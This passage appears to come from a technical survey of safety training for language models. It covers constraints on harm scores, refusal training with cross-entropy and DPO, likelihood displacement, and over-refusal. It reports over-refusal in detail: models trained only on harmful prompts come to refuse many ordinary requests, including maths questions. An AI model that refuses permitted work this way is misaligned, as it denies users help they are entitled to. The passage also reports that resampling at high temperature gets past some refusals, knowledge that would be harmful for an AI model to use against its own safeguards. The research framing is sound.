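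$$\bar C+t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le\tau$$

where $\bar C$ is the average score, $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\tau$ the limit. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". An unsafe model passes at most 10% of the time, where "unsafe" means that its true average is above the limit.

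The test does not limit how many answers are unsafe. With a limit of zero and only 20 held-out answers, a model would pass if half its answers scored −10 and half scored 5.

During training, HC-RLHF uses a stricter constraint to make it more likely that the model will pass:

$$\bar C+K\hat\sigma\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4t}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2t}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size. The standard deviation term reduces compensation somewhat, because very safe answers increase the standard deviation as well as lowering the average. With batches of 128 and 4,000 held-out prompts, $K$ is about 0.5. The even split between −10 and 5 gives $-2.5+0.5\times7.5=1.25$, which violates the constraint, but an even split between −20 and 5 still satisfies it.

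The held-out test needs no gradient, so it could count unsafe answers directly. If 30 of 4,000 held-out answers were unsafe, the measured share would be 0.75% and the 90% upper confidence limit would be about 0.93%. That would support a cap of 1% on unsafe answers, to the extent that the labels are reliable.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, every trained model passed the test and none proved unsafe on a larger dataset. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. In a single trial at each of five harm limits between 0 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 of 100 comparisons and more harmful in 29. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones, which may stop being true if people look for ways around the safety training.

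The meaning of the limit is also unclear, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. This training therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

### Constraining the worst scores

Chittepu and colleagues later replaced the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of scores in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They call the method RAD. It compares the quantiles of the trained model's scores with those of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. The quantile $Q(0.9)$, for instance, is the score that 90% of answers do not exceed. Ideally, every quantile would be at least as low as the reference model's, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint used in training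 is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\bigr)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which quantiles matter most, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

This formula counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose half the reference model's answers score −5 and half score 5, while half the new model's answers score −25 and half score 30. With equal weights, the improvement is $0.5\times20=10$, which meets the requirement of $\kappa=10$ used in the experiments. Yet the unsafe answers have become much worse, and the average has risen from 0 to 2.5. With equal weights, the constraint is looser than a limit on the average, because any model that lowers the average by 10 also satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint does not by itself establish dominance, but expect the quantiles that get worse to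 disappear as training converges.

Weights that focus on the highest scores are more useful. One choice, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst answers, such as the worst 1%, so very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. If the average of the worst 1% is zero or less, at most 1% of answers can score above zero. RAD does not guarantee this because it requires only an improvement over the reference model.

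The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using a limit of −10 on the average. The second column of the table gives the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, and the last two give pairwise judgements by GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
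|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight on a single quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The CVaR version gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, although its average harm score was worse. This is direct evidence that ranking two models by average harm can put them in the wrong order if the aim is to make unsafe answers rare. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the exponential version was about equally helpful. Equal weights did not improve safety, as expected from a looser constraint. RAD also trained its cost model on comparisons alone, so the shares of safe answers again depend on a zero point that the training did not fix.

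### Limiting the share of bad cases

A chance constraint limits the share of cases that exceed a threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to preserve a model's safety when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. They keep a set of harmful and harmless prompts with safe answers and measure how much the loss on each answer rises during fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i=-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

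Here $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning. A rise of 0.1 means that the stored answer has become about 10% less probable. The chance constraint allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples to exceed a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[\Delta_i>\tau]\le\alpha$$

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the average rise in loss can be low even when many examples have large rises. Their proof considers the case where the loss doesn't fall on any example. The average then gives some protection, because an average rise of $\mu$ limits the share of examples with rises above $\tau$ to $\mu/\tau$. In real fine-tuning, the loss falls on some examples, and those falls can offset any number of large rises.

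To get a gradient, they replace the indicator with an upper-bound surrogate, a ramp with slope $\beta$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\bigl(0,\;1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)\bigr)\le\alpha$$

The experiments use a threshold of 0.1, a slope of 10 and an allowance of 5%, so each example's term simplifies to $\max(0,10\,\Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the rise in its loss. For 100 examples, the terms can add up to at most 5. A single example with a rise of 0.5 uses the whole allowance, whereas the original constraint would permit five such examples. A rise of 0.005 on all 100 examples also uses the whole allowance, although each rise is far below the threshold.

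The ramp guarantees the 5% limit on the stored examples, but only because it is much stricter than that limit. With these settings, it amounts to clipping each rise at zero and capping the average at 0.005, which is the operation RePO applies to harm scores.

Training enforces the constraint by correcting each update, without a multiplier. If the ordinary fine-tuning step would increase the ramp average too quickly, the algorithm makes the smallest change that prevents this. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but the experiments used estimates from ten examples at a time.

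Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three chatbots on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned the chatbots on ordinary tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school maths problems), with harmful answers making up half of the data. Each cell below gives the percentage of 700 harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer, according to a moderation model, followed by accuracy on the task. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task's gradient and a safety gradient, and SafeLoRA edits the model after fine-tuning.

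| Training | Qwen 4B: sentiment | Qwen 4B: maths | Qwen 9B: sentiment | Qwen 9B: maths | Llama 8B: sentiment | Llama 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 43.0; 91.5 | 43.0; 28.0 | 43.4; 99.5 | 43.4; 38.0 | 55.3; 99.5 | 55.3; 18.5 |
| After safety training | 35.0; 94.0 | 35.0; 17.0 | 54.6; 98.0 | 54.6; 25.0 | 78.6; 83.0 | 78.6; 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6; 97.3 | 63.7; 63.3 | 67.0; 98.0 | 68.1; 30.0 | 91.0; 99.5 | 89.4; 35.5 |
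| SafeGrad | 44.5; 96.7 | 49.5; 54.2 | 60.4; 98.3 | 61.3; 31.7 | 83.1; 100 | 82.4; 35.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3; 95.2 | 35.8; 13.5 | 53.1; 96.7 | 50.1; 25.8 | 79.4; 87.8 | 77.8; 17.3 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0; 95.7 | 36.0; 26.7 | 53.9; 95.7 | 54.8; 32.5 | 77.6; 98.5 | 79.4; 26.8 |

The chance constraint kept the harm rate within about a point of its level before fine-tuning in every case. On the maths task, it was also more accurate than SafeLoRA, the other method in the table that held harm at this level. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it reduced maths accuracy most for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 63% to 27%.

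The 5% in the constraint limits the share of stored safe answers that become noticeably less probable, not the share of the chatbot's answers that are harmful, so it is unrelated to the harm rates of 34% to 79%. When the researchers varied this limit from 1% to 20% on the smaller Qwen model, the harm rate stayed between 30% and 32%. The first training stage, which used 5,000 safe answers, made two of the three chatbots more harmful. It raised Llama's harm rate from 55% to 79%, and the chance constraint then preserved that level. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying the constraint to the model's own answers in future work.

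### When an average is the better choice

An average is simple to estimate and gives a training signal from every answer. Clipping discards the harm signal from safe answers, which matters once harm is rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a batch of 128 contains about 1.3 unsafe answers on average, and 28% of batches contain none. Estimates based only on unsafe answers or the worst 1% are therefore noisy, and training on them can be unstable.

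A model can also meet a limit on average harm when it cannot meet a ban on all violations. A language model that samples its answers normally gives every possible token some probability, so every harmful answer has some probability too, and the model cannot exactly satisfy a requirement that no answer ever score above zero. RePO's penalty weight would therefore keep rising forever, so Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. Once the weight reaches the cap, the method is an ordinary fixed penalty. Peng and colleagues also concede that the theory that justifies multipliers for average constraints probably fails for a constraint on every answer.

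Capping the share of unsafe answers at, say, 1% avoids this impossibility. A developer could compute the gradient from clipped scores and set the multiplier by counting unsafe answers, as in the proxy-Lagrangian. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, half the answers are unsafe, which exceeds the 1% cap, so the multiplier would rise instead of falling as it would with the average score of −2.5.

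## Does making refusals more likely in training raise the refusal rate?

A limit on harm scores does not specify how the model should avoid harm. Many developers train one method directly by making refusals of harmful requests more probable. This usually raises the refusal rate, but in one experiment it made two chatbots refuse far less often. When the refusal rate does rise, the chatbot may start to refuse harmless requests too.

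### Cross-entropy on written refusals

The simplest method needs a written refusal $y$ for each harmful prompt $x$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of that refusal, added up over its tokens:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model opens its answer with either a refusal or "Sure, here is how". If training raises the probability of the refusal from 0.10 to 0.45, the loss on the opening falls from 2.30 to 0.80. But under greedy decoding the model still never refuses, because the compliant opening is still more likely, at 0.55.

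The loss can also fall without the model becoming more likely to refuse. The opening of an answer mostly determines whether it is a refusal, but the loss covers every token. If the opening contributes 2.3 to the loss and the rest of the refusal contributes 20, a model can cut the 20 to 10 by learning how refusals are usually phrased, and still be just as likely to comply.

A very low loss guarantees a high refusal rate on the training prompts. If a model gives the written refusal with probability $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$, which is never less than $1-p$. An average loss of 0.05 therefore means that a model that samples its answers fails to give the written refusal at most 5% of the time on those prompts. This makes cross-entropy a surrogate that bounds the failure rate from above, but the bound is loose because the loss rewards only one wording. A model that always refuses, choosing equally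 among ten wordings, has a loss of 2.30 on each of them, the same as a model that refuses only 10% of the time and always uses the written wording.

### The refusal rate depends on decoding

With random sampling, the model in the first example would refuse 45% of the time instead of never. Developers can also change the temperature $T$, which sets how random the sampling is. If a refusal and a compliant answer are the only two options, and the refusal has probability $p$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

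$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

For $p=0.9$, the refusal rate is 100% under greedy decoding, 90% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at a temperature of 2. For $p=0.1$, the corresponding rates are 0%, 10% and 25%. A high temperature therefore lowers the refusal rate on requests that the model would normally refuse and raises it on requests that the model would normally answer.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the first effect on seven models. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the samples were coherent refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, which a user could get by asking the same question ten times. If the samples that were not coherent refusals had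 been spread evenly over the prompts, about 57% of prompts would have had at least one. Most of these samples therefore probably came from a minority of prompts, though some may also have been incoherent. To make refusals more consistent, Howard, Su and colleagues start each answer greedily, keep it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample as usual. This raised the average share of coherent refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%.

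The second effect can go unnoticed during training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals and tracked its probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. That probability reached about 10% early in training. Greedy decoding would not reveal a probability that low, but a user sampling from the model would get a refusal about one time in ten. This result comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

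Testing each prompt only once can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some of this is measurement noise, since 5% to 12% of the requests changed verdict even under greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.

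### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the model gives to these two answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p^+}{p^-}-\log\frac{p_0^+}{p_0^-}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0^+$ and $p_0^-$ are the same probabilities before this training and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The loss falls when the difference between the two log-probabilities grows. For safety training, the preferred answer is normally the refusal.

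Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −16. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51, although the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must have become more likely, and the loss does not depend on which ones. The loss would also be 0.51 if the log-probabilities had ended at −2 and −6. The linear fairness constraint had a similar weakness, since it did not change when every applicant's score rose by the same amount.

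*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as another wording of the same refusal. But the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

Suppose a model represents three words by their position on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The model's internal state is a number, and increasing it changes each word's score by the increase times the word's position. To prefer "No" over "Never", training has to increase the state, which lowers the score of "No" less than that of "Never" but raises the score of "Yes". If the probabilities start at 5% for "Never", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Yes", increasing the state by 2 changes them to 0.1%, 13% and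 86%. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, but the most likely answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. They trained three models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, on average over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to long answers or conflicts between training examples, but this experiment had neither.

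### Safety training that reduced refusals

The main experiment used two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers had each chatbot generate two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as the preferred answer. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between the two. They then trained each chatbot with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

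The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the remaining prompts. The training had no helpfulness goal that could have competed with refusing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs showed only which refusal the reward model scored higher, not whether to refuse. As with "No" and "Never", training shifted probability away from both. The refusal rate also fell when training used only these pairs, and when it used only pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

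Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers look similar to the model. They measure this with the CHES score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The score is high when the sums for the preferred and rejected answers point in the same direction and the rejected answer's sum is longer. To test the score, models were trained on groups of 512 answer pairs from a general preference dataset, with scores that differed between groups. The preferred answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop in probability.

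Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so keeping only such pairs would probably give much of the benefit.

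### Objections and other fixes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards pairs that may still be informative. Their method makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. This tests each probability separately, whereas DPO considers only their difference. They emphasise gains in how often judges prefer the model's answers on general benchmarks, which do not show whether the method protects refusals.

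According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability if the answer wins comparisons more often than the current model implies. A refusal that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the model implies a win rate of 80%.

Displacement does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight families of base models to follow instructions and then applied DPO with a public safety dataset. The preferred answers became much less likely in the Gemma-2 model whose probabilities they tracked. Yet across the models, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, though it also led to more refusals of harmless requests and worse answers in general. The difference may be because these models had no earlier safety training and their data did not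 consist mostly of pairs of refusals from the model itself.

Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty on any change in the probability of either answer:

$$\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{p^+}{p_0^+}\right)+\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{p^-}{p_0^-}\right)$$

In the example with log-probabilities of −12 and −16, this is 0.43 for the preferred answer and 2.31 for the rejected one, so the loss now reflects the fall in both. But the penalty is symmetric, so it also discourages making a refusal more likely. Models trained with Suan were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO and refused fewer harmless requests. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings and left the other methods at their published defaults, so the comparison favours Suan.

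### Training only on harmful prompts

Even a surrogate that reliably raises refusals of harmful requests can cause over-refusal. If every training prompt is harmful, a model that refuses everything has the lowest possible loss. Two groups measured the effects of this kind of training. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, trained six models on about 700 harmful prompts for each of five topics.

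| Model and training topic | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, political manipulation | 9.5% → 84.8% | 2.0% → 74.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate speech | 64.6% → 99.6% | 0.4% → 18.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8% → 99.8% | 0.4% → 57.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal advice | 1.0% → 99.2% | 0.4% → 90.8% |

The harmless prompts in the first row come from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous, while those in the other rows are ordinary requests. Across all 30 combinations of model and topic, models trained this way refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues, who trained them, call the result unusable, although the models would pass any test with only harmful prompts.

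Over-refusal can also look like a safety gain. Qwen3-8B's share of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1% after training that covered only political requests. López-Ávila and colleagues say they cannot separate this improvement from the general rise in refusals.

Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals spread to harmless prompts because training on one prompt changes the model's response to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. Across the 75 prompts they measured, harmful requests had similar gradients to harmless ones that sound harmful, and this similarity hardly changed during training. So training the model to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" also makes it more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?".

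### Which harmless examples help?

The obvious correction is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers, but the results depend heavily on which prompts are added. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 refusals with 20,000 general instructions. Two of their three models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

In their work on refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues compared general instructions with harmless prompts they made by removing the harmful part of each harmful prompt. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video might become a request for a genuine one. The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training.

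| Test prompts | Before training | With about 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| Harmless but risky-looking (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary conversation (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |

The matched prompts did far better with about one-ninetieth as many examples, but did 6.5 points worse on harmful requests. Over-refusal was still higher than before training on every harmless set, although the paper's text describes the rate as below the starting level. Looser paraphrases worked less well. Dropping one detail from each matched prompt raised refusals of ordinary conversation from 21% to 55%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals with unusual wording and can flag answers that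 include an apology.

A model trained on 22,000 general instructions refused almost all school maths questions, which is surprising because over-refusal was much milder in Lu and colleagues' experiment with similar data. The two experiments used different models and tests, and may also have weighted the refusals differently. Reinforcement learning on the same Llama model caused no refusals of maths questions with either kind of harmless data, but it still raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 98.5% with general instructions and 57.1% with matched prompts.

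López-Ávila and colleagues also used prompts from close to the boundary, writing pairs of political requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. They used cross-entropy to train refusals of harmful prompts, and a different loss on harmless prompts to keep the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model. Adding the legitimate requests to the training data reduced refusals of similar requests in a separate test set from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The source of the helpful answers also seemed to matter, since replacing another model's answers with the model's own checked answers cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in a separate comparison. Most of these results come from one model and one random seed.

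Other methods act on the model's internal vectors. Lu and colleagues first train the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound similar, then teach it to refuse. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety, but they used XSTest's harmless prompts in the first stage, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) find a direction in the model's vectors that separates refused from answered prompts. They train the model to increase a harmful prompt's component along this direction by a fixed fraction and to reduce a harmless prompt's component by the same fraction. This target is two-sided, but it is still a surrogate because it doesn't include the refusal rate.

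### A limit on each side

A developer can state the actual requirement with two rate constraints:

$$r(Q_{\text{harmful}})\ge 1-\kappa_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(Q_{\text{harmless}})\le\kappa_2$$

As with the fairness constraints, the developer can use the surrogates for gradients and counted refusals to set a multiplier for each constraint. Suppose the developer wants the model to refuse at least 80% of harmful prompts and at most 5% of harmless ones. The Qwen model that refused 84.8% of harmful prompts and 74.0% of harmless ones meets the first limit but far exceeds the second, so the first multiplier would fall slightly and the second would rise sharply. A fixed mixture of training data cannot adjust automatically in this way.

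Kasliwal and colleagues use refusal counts more simply, after training. They train one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply, changing only a small set of parameters that seems to control refusal. They add the difference between the copies to the original model, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. Then they choose the $\alpha$ that gives the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. Choosing $\alpha$ this way resembles adjusting a threshold. Refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.6% to 15.8%, and four of the 30 edited models exceeded their caps, by at most 2.8 percentage points.

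The two limits may be impossible to meet together. The next table shows Gemma-3-4B's refusal rates at different values of $\alpha$ when any parameter could change. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Strength α | Hate speech | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.0; 0.6 | 13.4; 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 86.4; 1.0 | 47.2; 4.2 |
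| 1.5 | 92.4; 1.4 | 89.0; 40.2 |
| 2.0 | 96.8; 4.2 | 99.0; 89.2 |
| 2.5 | 98.6; 23.8 | 99.8; 96.8 |

For hate speech, strengths of 1.5 and 2.0 satisfy a floor of 90% and a cap of 10%, but no tested strength does so for health advice. The restricted version also fails on health advice, where its 9.6% is within the cap but its 52.2% is far below the floor. Multipliers would keep growing in such a case, so the developer would have to relax a limit, train the model to better distinguish the two kinds of request, or redraw the line between them. Rewarding safe partial answers, as OpenAI does, avoids some of the conflict because the model does not have to choose between refusing and complying.

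The choice of harmless prompts also determines what the cap means. If 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous and the model refuses 74% of those and none of the others, its overall refusal rate is 0.74%, which meets a cap of 1%. People who ask such questions for their work would still have most of them refused, so harmless prompts that sound dangerous need their own cap. There must also be enough prompts to check whether the model meets the cap. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so even a model that refused none of them could have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence, which is above a 1% cap.

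Anthropic reports how Claude Opus 5 responds to both harmful and benign requests, but its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests counts safe partial answers as successes, which a refusal rate would not. Kasliwal and colleagues recommend comparing over-refusal between models that refuse harmful prompts at similar rates, because otherwise the stricter model usually looks better at refusing harmful prompts and worse on over-refusal. Published rates should also be reported with the temperature and the number of answers per prompt, because decoding affects the results. Larsen found that one answer per prompt was enough under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 even three answers matched the verdict from many samples only about 95% of the time.
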